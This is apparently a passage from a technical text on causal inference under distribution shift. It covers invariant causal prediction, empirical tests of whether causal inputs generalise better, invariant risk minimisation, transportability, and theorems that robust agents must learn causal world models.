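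A hidden confounder can make the method reject a true cause. Suppose H is unmeasured, X1 = H + noise, and Y = X1 + H + noise, where H and both noise terms have variance 1. The effect of X1 on Y is 1, but the regression slope is 1.5 because X1 is also correlated with H. If the variance of the noise in X1 rises to 4 in a second environment, the slope falls to 1.2 and the test rejects X1. Peters and colleagues describe an extension for this case, which searches for a number b such that Y − bX1 has the same distribution in both environments. In this example, only b = 1 works. The search takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, and it is valid only if the hidden confounder does not change across environments.

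The barometer from the first section shows how the method can go wrong when a cause is not measured. The chance of a storm at a given reading was the same in the calm summer and the stormy winter, but storms were more common in winter. Without a separate measurement of air pressure, the method therefore rejects the empty set, accepts the barometer and selects it as a cause of storms. Adding air pressure to the data would correct the mistake, because pressure and the barometer would each pass the test alone, and the accepted sets would have no variable in common. Adding a third environment in which somebody sets the dial at random would also correct it.

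The environments must also differ enough. With only one environment, every relation is trivially the same across environments, so the method accepts the empty set and selects nothing. Several environments can still be uninformative if effects cancel. In an example from Peters and colleagues, Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise, so the direct effect of A on Y cancels its effect through B. Suppose one experiment fixes A at its mean of zero and another fixes B at zero. If the noise in B has the same distribution as A, then Y has the same distribution in both experiments as it does without intervention, and the method misses both causes. Peters and colleagues prove that in a linear model with Gaussian noise and no hidden variables, experimenters can avoid this by fixing each input in turn at a value other than its mean.

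Feedback is another difficulty for gene data, because the proof does not allow loops that include Y. *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects* analyses 5,247 gene perturbations in a human cell line. It finds that one gene affects another in 3.1% of ordered pairs, and that the effect goes both ways in 2.4% of those. If yeast is similar, loops that include both genes of a predicted pair exist but are uncommon.

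### Woodward on the range of an invariant relation

Peters and colleagues deliberately leave the word "causality" out of their main assumption, which only requires a relation to be the same across the environments studied. Such a relation need not be causal, as the barometer example shows. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward connects invariance to causality by specifying which changes matter, arguing that a relation between X and Y is causal if it would still hold under at least some interventions on X.

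A causal relation may hold for only a narrow range of interventions. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hung from it, until the weight is heavy enough to deform it permanently. Within that limit, changing the weight changes the length as the rule predicts, so for Woodward the rule is causal even though it is not universal. He contrasts this with the older view that causal explanation needs laws without exceptions, which biology and economics rarely have. On his account, invariance comes in degrees. A relation between two yeast genes might hold across a thousand deletions and fail at a higher temperature. To decide whether to rely on it in a new environment, a researcher has to know both whether it is causal and under what conditions it holds.

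Critics object that the account is circular because its definition of an intervention already mentions causes. Woodward accepts that he has not reduced causation to something else, but replies that the circularity is harmless. To judge whether a change in X is an intervention, one needs to know about other causal relations, such as whether the change affects Y other than through X, but not whether X causes Y, which is the question at issue.

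The yeast tests fit Woodward's reply well. The researchers had to assume that a deletion does not act directly on other genes, but they did not have to know which genes regulate which. The neighbouring pairs show that such background assumptions can be false. Checking them takes further causal knowledge, so the reply leaves a regress similar to the one that Sober accepted in his answer to Hume.

### Independent mechanisms and sparse change

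Woodward's account says what it is for a relation to survive interventions but not how often new environments will leave a given relation alone. The principle of independent mechanisms offers a starting point. It extends to many variables the assumption that Schölkopf and colleagues made about a single cause and its effect. In the small example, the joint distribution splits along the causal order into

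P(x1, y, x2) = P(x1) P(y∣x1) P(x2∣y)

Each factor describes one mechanism. According to the principle, no factor carries information about the others, and one can change while the rest stay the same. Economists have discussed this property since the 1940s as "autonomy", Trygve Haavelmo's term for it.

The principle allows mechanisms to change separately but leaves open how many will change at once. *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) adds the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. For instance, raising the variance of X1 from 1 to 4 changes only P(x1). If a learner instead factors the distribution in the reverse order, as P(x2) P(y∣x2) P(x1∣y), the same shift changes all three factors: the variance of X2 rises from 3 to 6, the slope of Y on X2 from 2/3 to 5/6,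 and the slope of X1 on Y from 1/2 to 4/5.

A learner that has seen both environments can prefer the order in which fewer factors change, which here is the causal one. A learner that already knows the causal order needs to relearn only one factor in the new environment instead of three, which should take less data. Methods such as invariant risk minimisation extend the search for stable relations to neural networks, which must also learn suitable variables.

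How often change is sparse is an empirical question. A gene deletion is a favourable case, because the experimenter designs it to alter one mechanism. *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects* reports that only 41% of the perturbations in the human cell line significantly affected the expression of any other gene. This is only indirect evidence of sparse change, because changing one mechanism can alter thousands of expression levels downstream. The hospitals in the X-ray study are a less favourable case, because they differed in several ways at once. If every mechanism changes, the causal order has no fewer changes than any other order.

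### Three environments for a whole causal model

Invariant causal prediction is used to find the causes of one outcome. Reconstructing the causal relations among all variables is harder, and earlier results for nonlinear mechanisms either needed more environments as the number of variables grew or assumed Gaussian noise. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that three environments can be enough to reconstruct these relations, however many variables there are. The mechanisms can be almost any smooth functions, but they must be identical in all three environments, while the distributions of the noise variables differ.

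Their proof compares how steeply the logarithm of the probability density changes as one variable moves and the others stay fixed. Suppose that Y = X + noise. In the base environment, X and the noise both have variance 1. In the first auxiliary environment, X has variance 4 and the noise has variance 2. In the second, X has variance 2 and the noise has variance 4. In the direction of Y, the slope in the base environment minus the slope in the auxiliary environment is −(y − x)/2 for the first and −3(y − x)/4 for the second. The ratio of these differences is 2/3 wherever y ≠ x. In the direction of X, the ratio depends on both variables. It is 3/2 where x = y = 1, and 2/3 where x = 0 and y = 1.

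With nonlinear mechanisms, the subtraction removes a term that depends only on the mechanisms, and the division removes the steepness of the mechanism that sets Y. Both steps work because the mechanisms are the same in all environments, and the division is why two auxiliary environments are needed instead of one. If a variable causes no others, its ratio then depends only on its own noise and is independent of all the other variables, which is not true of a variable that causes others. An algorithm can therefore find a variable without effects, remove it, and repeat until all the variables are in causal order. Montagna and Locatello also prove that the same data determine the mechanisms, up to a relabelling of the noise values. A researcher could then answer counterfactual questions, such as what a particular cell's expression levels would have been if it had lacked a certain gene.

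These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. The causal relations must contain no loops, and no hidden confounder may influence the measured variables. The values of the measured variables must determine the noise. Effects must not cancel as they do in the example with A and B, and the environments must differ irregularly enough. The theorem also applies to the exact distributions, which a finite sample can only approximate.

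So far the evidence comes from synthetic data. Montagna and Locatello generated random causal models with 3 to 20 variables and 3,000 observations per environment. The estimated order contradicted about 10% of the true causal links with three variables and about 30% with 20, compared with about half for a random order. Established methods did no better than chance, but they were designed for a single environment and could not use the differences between the three environments. Montagna and Locatello describe their algorithm as a check on the theory, not as a serious proposal for practical use.

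The theorem also requires the noise in every variable to change between environments, which is the opposite of sparse change. This includes the noise of Y, and a change there would make invariant causal prediction reject the true causes. The two methods therefore suit different data. Montagna and Locatello leave open how much of the causal order a learner can recover when only some of the noise distributions change. Gene deletions also violate the theorem's conditions, because deleting a gene replaces the mechanism that sets its expression level, and the theorem allows only the noise to differ. In theory, three environments would be enough for all 6,170 yeast genes, but researchers would have to create them by some means other than deletion.

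## Causal inputs against all inputs in sixteen prediction tasks about people

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used all available inputs with models restricted to causal inputs on 16 prediction tasks, nearly all about individual people. On every task, the models with all inputs did at least as well in both the source and target environments. The study tested whether, as many researchers expect, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome keeps its accuracy in a new environment, because the mechanism that sets the outcome stays the same while other correlations change. This expectation is the reverse of the yeast result, in which most of the relations that invariant causal prediction found turned out to be causal.

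### Sorting the inputs

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a collection of datasets with a natural division between source and target. The other two use American surveys of medical spending and household income. The tasks include predicting whether an adult earns more than $56,000, whether a citizen voted in a presidential election, and whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. Source and target differ in region, schooling, type of insurance or a similar characteristic. For example, the voting models learn from data on the United States outside the South and then make predictions about the South.

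In the diabetes task, the source is white respondents to a national health survey and the target is respondents of other races, about 1.4 million people in all. Nastl and Hardt sorted the survey's 25 inputs with the help of medical and social research.

| Group | Inputs in the diabetes task | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status | Almost certainly affects diabetes, and the reverse is hard to argue |
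| Arguably causal (13 more) | Body mass index, diet, exercise, alcohol, income, mental health and others | May affect diabetes, but diabetes may also affect it, or the effect is uncertain |
| Anti-causal (6) | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, heart disease and others | Almost certainly an effect of diabetes |
| Other (2) | State, year of the survey | No clear causal link |

The first group is deliberately strict. It leaves out obesity, a well-known risk factor, because insulin treatment can also make patients gain weight. Nastl and Hardt therefore also ran every test with a broad selection, which combines the first two groups and should contain most of the true causes that the survey measured. The strict selection is even narrower in the two intensive-care tasks, where it has five of 7,491 inputs, compared with 1,445 in the broad selection.

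For each task and each selection of inputs, they trained between 12 and 23 kinds of model. These included boosted decision trees, a standard choice for data in tables, several neural networks, and methods designed to withstand distribution shifts. They tried 50 settings of each and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out source data, so no target data influenced the choice.

### All inputs did best on every task

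Within statistical error, using all inputs gave the highest accuracy in both source and target on all 16 tasks, and the broad causal selection did better than the strict one. On seven tasks, models with the strict selection did little more than give everybody the most common label.

The size of the advantage varied greatly. The approximate ranges below come from the scales of four of Nastl and Hardt's accuracy charts. Each range covers all three selections and a predictor that always gives the most common label.

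| Task | Target | Accuracy in the source | Accuracy in the target | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Respondents who are not white | 87–88% | 82–84% | 4–5 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 96–98% | 95–96% | 1–2 |
| Income | New England | 70–80% | 60–80% | 2–8 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 90–96% | 87–89% | 2–6 |

Most respondents do not have diabetes, so always predicting "no" is right about 87% of the time in the source, and the best model improves on that by at most about one percentage point. The choice of inputs therefore has little effect on accuracy in this task, but can change it by ten points or more in the income task. Accuracy is a crude measure when one label is rare, but Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusion using balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight.

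Causal inputs did not reduce the drop in accuracy from source to target either. The drop was significantly smaller with all inputs on seven tasks. The strict selection had the smaller drop only for deaths in hospital, where its models always predicted the most common label. But a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that any relation between inputs and outcome has changed. On the diabetes task, a predictor that always outputs "no" loses 4.7 points only because diabetes is more common in the target, and the trained models lose about as much.

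Five tasks have inputs that are probably effects of the outcome. Used alone, these inputs predicted no better in the source than always guessing the most common label, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the target. But adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the target on all five. Doctors routinely infer a disease from its effects, and an effect such as high blood pressure may add little on its own but still help to distinguish two people with the same age, weight and habits.

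Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they probably sorted some inputs wrongly, so they checked whether this could explain the result. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the broad selection, and tried 500 random selections on each of 14 tasks. Some selections clearly beat the full set, but only on one task, which is to predict whether a pupil at a new school will solve an exercise at the first attempt. Models did better on this task without the input that records which skill the exercise tests, such as rounding, even though this input is one of the clearest causes in the study. The mix of skills differs greatly between schools, so the reason may be poor coverage of skills in the training data, but Nastl and Hardt don't explain the finding.

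### Invariant risk minimisation

Sorting inputs by hand works for a survey but not for the pixels of an image. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a method for learning stable features from several environments. One part of the model, φ, turns the inputs into a representation, and a classifier w predicts the label from it. If R^e is the average error in environment e, the method looks for the φ and w that

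minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘φ), provided that w is the best classifier for φ in every training environment.

The sum runs over the training environments, and w∘φ means applying φ, then w. The condition rules out any representation whose best classifier differs between environments. In practice, researchers replace it with a penalty that grows when a small change to w would lower the error in one of the environments.

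*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates the kind of failure that the method should prevent. An object's shape predicts its label equally well in every environment, while its colour agrees with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the target. An ordinary model relies on colour, and its accuracy falls from nearly 99% to 14%. A model that uses only shape stays near 85%. If colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another, the label's probability given colour would differ between them, so the condition would exclude colour.

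Nastl and Hardt note that Rosenfeld and colleagues later identified major failures of the method. It can fail when changes in unstable inputs offset each other. Suppose S1 = aY + noise and S2 = bY + noise, where Y and both noise terms have variance 1. In the first training environment a = 1 and b = 2, and in the second a = 2 and b = 1. Each input's relation to Y changes, but S1 + S2 equals 3Y + noise in both environments. The condition therefore permits predicting from the sum, which explains 82% of the variance of Y. In a target where a = b = −1, the sum becomes −2Y + noise and the predictions have the wrong sign. A third training environment would usually rule out this combination, but a third unstable input would make new ones possible.

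Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, found a related weakness when they added an invariance condition to another training objective, which rewards representations that keep the classes apart. In their example, one input always equals the label. Suppose a second input disagrees with the label 1% of the time in one training environment and 2% in another. A representation that contains only the second input satisfies the condition and scores almost as well as the best one. The best classifier for this representation copies the second input, so if that input disagrees with the label 98% of the time in the target, the classifier is wrong 98% of the time. This happens even though the source covers every combination of the two inputs.

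Eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks had at least two training environments with enough data to test invariant risk minimisation and four related methods. None of the five methods did better than ordinary models with the broad causal selection of inputs. On three of the eight tasks, the accuracy of invariant risk minimisation was indistinguishable from that of a causal selection. The experiment cannot show whether the method found the causal inputs there or just predicted poorly. Nastl and Hardt could apply invariant causal prediction to six tasks, and it selected no inputs on five of them.

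### Worst cases and ordinary shifts

These results do not refute the theory, as Nastl and Hardt stress, because the theory concerns the worst case. If the target may differ from the source through any intervention on the inputs, however large, no other model has a lower maximum error than one that uses all direct causes of the outcome. The proof requires that the data include every direct cause and that the mechanism producing the outcome stay the same.

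Both conditions are doubtful for data about people. A survey with 25 inputs cannot contain every cause of diabetes, and a causal effect found in one place may be much weaker in another. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California.

Even if both conditions hold, the model with the best worst case can predict less accurately than another model in most environments. In the small example from the yeast section, predicting Y from its cause X1 alone gives a mean squared error of 1. Averaging X1 with X2, an effect of Y, lowers the error to 1/2. If the target environment adds a constant c to X2, the error of the average becomes 1/2 + c²/4, while the error of X1 alone stays at 1. Using X2 therefore helps until c exceeds about 1.4. The worst-case criterion allows any value of c, so it excludes X2.

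Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulations with linear and nonlinear mechanisms, where they shifted the outcome, its causes, its effects or the confounders by increasing amounts. Using all inputs gave the best predictions in the target, except when a large shift affected only the effects of the outcome, in which case causal inputs did better.

Fokoué constructs a case where the shift is large enough. Two independent variables U and Z determine the outcome, Y = 2U + Z + noise. The model receives a noisy measurement of U and a second input equal to sZ + noise, where s is 1 in the source and −1 in the target. High values of the second input therefore go with high values of Y in the source and low values in the target. The mean squared error of a model with both inputs is about 18 times as high in the target as in the source, however large the sample. If the model also receives Z,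 its error is only 6% higher in the target.

The second model has information that the first lacks, so this does not compare causal inputs with all inputs. We can calculate the missing case if we assume that every noise term has a variance of 0.04, which gives roughly the reported ratio. The model with both inputs then has an error of 0.23 in the source and 4.08 in the target, while a model with only the measurement of U has an error of 1.19 in both. Dropping the unstable input is right if its sign is sure to reverse, but keeping it gives a lower average error if the sign reverses in fewer than about a quarter of new environments. In Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, the useful non-causal inputs seem to have kept their signs, though Fokoué may be right that no model can guarantee good predictions across all environments unless it reflects causal structure.

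A reversal is most likely when people act on the predictions. Nastl and Hardt point to an attempt in the 1990s to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Among the hospital patients in the data, those with a history of asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. A model that learned this relation would predict well at any hospital with the same policy. But if doctors used it to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would miss the treatment that had made the prediction correct.

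### Why extra inputs may help

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple explanation for why using all inputs works well under shifts that do not reverse any relation. If the source and target contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best possible classifier for the source is also the best for the target. With few inputs and many examples, modern methods come close to this classifier, so it helps to give them all the available information. The argument is correct if the proportions depend only on the inputs, which is covariate shift with coverage.

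Leaving out inputs can break this condition. If obesity raises the risk of diabetes and is more common in the target, the share of people with diabetes at each level of education changes between source and target, though it may stay the same at each combination of education and obesity. A concept shift can therefore affect a model that uses only education without affecting one that uses both inputs.

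This explanation probably does not fit all the tasks. One measure of how much the relation between inputs and label changed was 0.10 for diabetes and 641 for food stamps. The measure has no natural scale, so these numbers do not translate into lost accuracy, but they suggest that the relation changed considerably for food stamps, where models using all inputs also did best.

Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to shifts in hidden confounders, which make even the causal inputs' relation to the outcome unstable. Other inputs may then help because they carry information about the confounders. Household composition, for example, might partly reflect economic circumstances that a survey on food stamps does not record.

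They demonstrate the problem with a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation holds within every group but reverses when the groups are combined. As an invented example, suppose three hospitals treat patients whose illness has a severity of 0, 2 and 4 respectively. Doctors give larger doses of a drug for more severe illness, so that the average dose in each hospital equals the severity, with a variance of 1. A patient's health equals the dose minus three times the severity. Within each hospital, one more unit of the drug raises health by 1. But a regression on the combined data gives a slope of −1.2, because the largest doses go to the sickest patients.

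At a fourth hospital with a severity of 6, the average health is −12. The regression predicts −8.7 for a patient with the average dose, while a model that starts from the combined averages and applies the drug's true effect predicts 0. The regression therefore gives the better forecast even though its slope has the wrong sign, but a doctor who took that slope for the drug's effect would withhold a useful treatment. A model that also uses each hospital's average dose can both forecast health and guide treatment. It learns that health equals the dose minus three times the average dose, which is also correct at the fourth hospital.

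In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, a linear regression on X alone likewise learned the wrong direction, as did invariant risk minimisation and two other methods designed for new environments. Adding the mean, spread and quantiles of X in each environment restored the right direction. Adding another input with information about the hidden confounder improved the predictions further. Reddy and colleagues also prove that, to predict well under such shifts, a model generally has to learn relations specific to each environment, not only invariant ones.

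As evidence that this happens in practice, the paper reports signs of hidden confounding in widely used datasets about people. Models that learned more environment-specific relations tended to be more accurate in both the source and the target, and adding informative non-causal inputs improved performance. These results are consistent with the paper's explanation but do not establish it. A change in P(y∣x) can come from a hidden confounder or from a change in the mechanism, as when a state rewrites its eligibility rules, and data on x and y alone cannot always distinguish these cases.

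This account also doesn't explain why the substitutes for the hidden variable were reliable. In Fokoué's example, Z is such a hidden confounder, and the second input is a good substitute for it in the source. Adding this input causes the error to rise eighteenfold because its relation to Z reverses in the target. Extra inputs help under hidden confounding only if their relation to the hidden variable stays reasonably stable. This is another invariance assumption. Using all inputs succeeded on the 16 tasks, which suggests that the assumption often holds for surveys and medical records.

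### When the differing variable is measured

Researchers can do better if they know which variable differs between the environments and have measured it. Suppose a trial finds that a treatment helps 10% of young patients and 30% of old ones. In a population that is 80% young, it helps 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% of patients. In a population that is 30% young, it helps 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24%. The rate for each age group transfers if age is the only relevant difference between the populations, but the overall rate does not.

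Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim generalised this calculation in their theory of transportability. In its simplest form, the transport formula is

P*(y∣do(x)) = Σ_z P(y∣do(x), z) P*(z)

The asterisk marks the target, and do(x) means that somebody sets x from outside instead of observing it. The variable z, here age, is the one that differs between source and target. The first factor comes from the trial in the source, and the second needs only a count of young and old people in the target, so nobody has to repeat the experiment there. The formula resembles reweighting source examples under covariate shift, but it gives the effect of an intervention, and a causal argument has to justify the choice of z.

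The right weights depend on how z relates to the treatment. Age is fixed before the treatment, so the weights are its overall distribution in the target. If z is an effect of the treatment, such as the level of a drug in the blood, the weights are its distribution among people in the target who receive that treatment. If the task is only to predict y from an observed x, the weights are P*(z∣x), since people with different values of x may differ in age.

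No transport formula exists whenever two causal models fit everything the researchers know, including all their data from both populations, but imply different effects in the target. Suppose the trial reported only the average of 14% and did not record age. The treatment might then help 17.5% of the young and none of the old, or none of the young and 70% of the old. In a population that is 30% young, the average could be from about 5% to 49%. If the trial did record age but nobody knows the ages in the target, the average there lies between 10% and 30%.

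Recording the missing ages would narrow both ranges, but more data from the same trial would not. Recording ages does not help if the populations also differ in an unmeasured variable that changes the effect, or if the treatment works differently for people of the same age in the target population. Researchers then need outcome data from the target population, or an argument for a limit on how large the difference can be.

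In the food stamps task, the eligibility rules could serve as z if the survey recorded them. A model trained on several states could then combine what it learned under each rule with the rule that applies in the new state. However, the formula cannot give an estimate for a rule that no state in the training data uses.

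## What an agent must know to act well after any local change

In each of Nastl and Hardt's sixteen prediction tasks, a model had to predict only one target and could do well without knowing which inputs caused it. But Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if an agent's decisions stay close to the best possible after every change in a large set, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The proof makes no assumptions about the agent's training or internal design.

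Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but they proved only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A regulator that responds identically to every state meets this condition.

### Low regret after every intervention

Richens and Everitt illustrate their theorem with examples about doctors. In a simplified version of one, a doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug that relieves the symptoms of a disease but doesn't cure it. Prescribing is worth +1 if the patient has the disease and −1 if not. Not prescribing is worth 0. If 80% of patients have the disease, prescribing is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average.

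The causal model in the theorem consists of a graph and a set of tables. The graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Each variable's table describes its mechanism by giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values.

A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, for example by setting it to a constant, adding 2 to it or swapping yes and no. A mixture of local interventions applies one of several such rules at random. A cure that works on 40% of patients is a mixture, because it sets the disease to "absent" in 40% of cases and leaves it unchanged in the rest.

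A policy assigns a decision to everything the agent might observe, and its regret is how far its average payoff falls below the best policy's. Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ after every mixture of local interventions on its environment. According to the theorem, the agent's decisions then determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the payoff. The model is exact when δ is 0, and for small δ the error in each probability grows at most in proportion to δ. The model's graph may lack arrows for weak effects, but it contains no false ones.

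Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find a policy with low regret after any of these interventions, even for other payoffs, without new data. If an unnecessary prescription reduced the payoff by 5 instead of 1, prescribing would be worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 on average, and a doctor who knew the rate of disease would stop prescribing.

Knowing all the correlations in an environment is not enough to act well after any local change. Suppose 60% of patients have the disease, and fever occurs in 90% of them and in 10% of the others. Only 14% of patients without fever have the disease, so the doctor is right not to prescribe for them. The hospital then starts giving every patient a medicine that removes fever. Because the disease causes the fever, 60% of patients still have the disease, and prescribing is worth 0.2 on average. If fever caused the disease instead, with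 the same correlations, the medicine would lower the rate of disease to 14%, and prescribing would be worth −0.71 on average.

Both causal directions fit the hospital's earlier records perfectly, so a learner with no other data or assumptions cannot know which policy to use. Richens and Everitt conclude that the transfer problem contains a causal discovery problem. Unlabelled data from changed environments can help solve it. For example, a cure that made the disease rarer would also make fever rarer if the disease causes fever, but not if fever causes the disease.

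### How decisions reveal probabilities

Suppose an observer knows the payoffs but not how common the disease is. She can work it out by watching how the agent's decision changes across a series of environments. In each one, the disease is absent from a randomly chosen share q of patients, and the rest are like normal patients. If the normal rate is 80%, prescribing is worth

(1 − q) × 0.6 − q × 1 = 0.6 − 1.6q

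This is positive while q is below 0.375 and negative above it, so an optimal agent stops prescribing at 0.375. For a normal disease rate p, the same calculation gives p = 1 / (2(1 − q)), where q is the point at which the agent stops. The observer sees the agent stop at 0.375 and concludes that p is 0.8. If the agent doesn't prescribe when q is 0, p is below one half, and the observer can instead mix in an environment where everybody has the disease.

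The observer can find causes in the same way. Suppose contaminated water may contribute to the disease, and nothing else influences both the water and the disease. She repeats the test with everybody drinking contaminated water, with everybody drinking clean water, and with the water supply left alone.

| Water supply | Share q at which the agent stops prescribing | Implied rate of disease |
|---|---|---|
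| Contaminated for everybody | 0.375 | 80% |
| Clean for everybody | 0.167 | 60% |
| Left alone | 0.286 | 70% |

The first two rates differ, so the water affects the disease. The third is halfway between them, so half of all patients normally drink contaminated water. The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the payoff to its direct causes, then to their causes, and so on. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the same reasoning as an intuition. To control the payoff despite disturbances, an agent has to know how the payoff's direct causes affect it and what affects those causes. The agent doesn't need to observe these variables, so the doctor in the example might see neither the water supply nor the disease.

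An agent with some regret may stop too early or too late. If δ is 0.04, it can stop anywhere between 0.35 and 0.40, where the two decisions differ in value by at most 0.04. The observer's estimate of the disease rate then lies between 77% and 83%. If δ is 0.08, the range is 74% to 87%, so doubling the regret roughly doubles the possible error.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. When the agent's regret could be up to 30% of the difference in value between its two decisions, the method still found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They simulated the agent's decisions instead of training agents, by calculating the best decision and, where the regret bound allowed, choosing at random between it and the alternative.

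### Which changes, and who knows about them

The theorem requires low regret after interventions on every variable that matters. A doctor who only ever meets values of q up to 0.3 should always prescribe, so her decisions show only that the disease rate is at least 71%. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to still need some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. The required interventions don't include every kind of change. For example, a hospital that starts admitting only severe cases changes which patients are selected, which is not an intervention on a single mechanism.

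The agent also knows which intervention has occurred. Without this knowledge, the doctor could not tell an environment with q = 0.3 from one with q = 0.4 and would have to make the same decision in both. Richens and Everitt argue that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge needed for the first is also needed for the second. This argument is sound, but it doesn't cover how an agent could find out what has changed.

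Two papers from 2026 address the harder case. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that tracks the probability of each combination of state and environment. Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that she is in the normal hospital, where 80% of patients have the disease, or in one where nobody does. If her first patient is healthy, the probability that she is in the normal hospital falls to 1/6, and the next patient has a 13% chance of having the disease. She should prescribe only if the probability that she is in the other hospital is below 0.375, the same threshold as before. The paper proves that, when planning a fixed number of steps ahead, the best achievable payoff keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on.

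*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that earlier theorems treat the agent as a rule that turns a known task or environment into a policy, so an observer can recover the model by varying that input. If the agent instead sees only its own past observations and actions, any information it has about the environment has to be in its memory.

The theorem also requires that no single policy is best in every environment. If unnecessary prescriptions did no harm, a doctor could always prescribe and have no regret anywhere, without knowing how common the disease is. The theorem also excludes a few environments in which some variables never affect the best decision. For example, a variable might change how much the payoff varies but not its average. These cases depend on an exact coincidence in the probabilities or payoffs, so a slight change to either would remove them.

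### When actions change the environment

In the original example, the drug does not cure the disease, so the doctor's decisions have no effect on who is ill. Richens and Everitt's proof requires that the agent's decisions not affect the environment, although they expected the result to hold without this condition. The condition excludes most of robotics and medicine. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents that adapt to changes must have learned a causal model even if their actions affect the environment.

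A simple case is an agent that controls a garden sprinkler, with a payoff that depends on whether the grass is wet and how much water the agent uses. Rain can wet the grass, and the chance of rain depends on the month. The sprinkler also wets the grass, so the agent's decisions depend partly on the effects of its own actions, and the observer has to separate those effects from the rest of the environment.

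*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan from the same year, gives a worked example. The agent's action affects a variable B, which may in turn affect a variable A. All three are 0 or 1, and the payoff is 1 if the action equals A and 0 otherwise. The observer first sets B to 0, so that the action can no longer influence A through B. She then mixes in an environment where A is always 1. The agent changes its action when this second environment makes up 2/7 of the mixture, which implies that A has a 70% probability of being 0 when B is 0. The probability is 10% when B is 1, so B affects A.

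In the workshop version, the observer must already know which variables the action directly affects and how, and the algorithm recovers the rest of the model. The agent must also be optimal, and no single action can be best for every combination of the other variables that determine the payoff. Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the result to decisions made in sequence and to environments with several agents. Under certain conditions, one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for the other agents.

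### Agents that can reach many goals

An agent may also have to pursue new goals in an environment that stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach enough different goals must have learned to predict the results of its actions.

The environment in this theorem has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. For each state s and action a, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. These transition probabilities are the model that the agent must have learned. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching a certain place and then performing a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, it reaches every goal at least 80% as often as the best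 agent would. The error in each estimated probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 80% and an agent with a failure rate of 0.2, the model's error is at most 6.3 percentage points if goals have 101 steps and 2 points if they have 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. With 1,001 steps, its error for the same transition is at most 5.7 points.

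The proof again relies on the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a robot lifts a box from a shelf successfully 80% of the time and drops it otherwise. The observer gives it a choice between two goals, succeeding at most k times in ten attempts or succeeding more than k times. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. If k is 7, the second goal is better, with a 68% chance of being met. If k is 8, the first is better, with a 62% chance. Because the robot switches goals between 7 and 8, the observer can conclude that the chance of a successful lift is between about 74% and 84%. With 100 attempts and a switch between 79 and 80, the range would be about 79.4% to 80.4%.

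The theorem requires that every state can be reached from every other because the robot has to return to the shelf between attempts. A sequence of actions that leads back to the shelf with a probability above zero is enough. The goals have no deadline, so the robot can keep trying, and it eventually returns with probability 1.

If dropping a box permanently broke the robot's arm, the robot could attempt ten lifts only if the first nine succeeded. The goal of succeeding at most k times in ten lifts would then be impossible for every k below 9. For k = 9, the robot's choice would depend only on whether the tenth lift is more likely to succeed than to fail. The robot's choices on these goals would show whether the chance of success is above one half, but not whether it is 60% or 95%.

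Stationarity ensures there is a single probability to find. If wear steadily reduced the success rate from 90% to 70% over 100 attempts, the robot would still switch near 80, but a rate of 80% would be correct only halfway through. Including wear in the state description would make the transition probabilities constant, but the robot could then never return to a state with less wear unless somebody can repair the arm. An environment that changes irreversibly therefore violates either stationarity or the condition that the agent can return to earlier states, depending on how the researcher defines the states.

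### Reaching a state and controlling it

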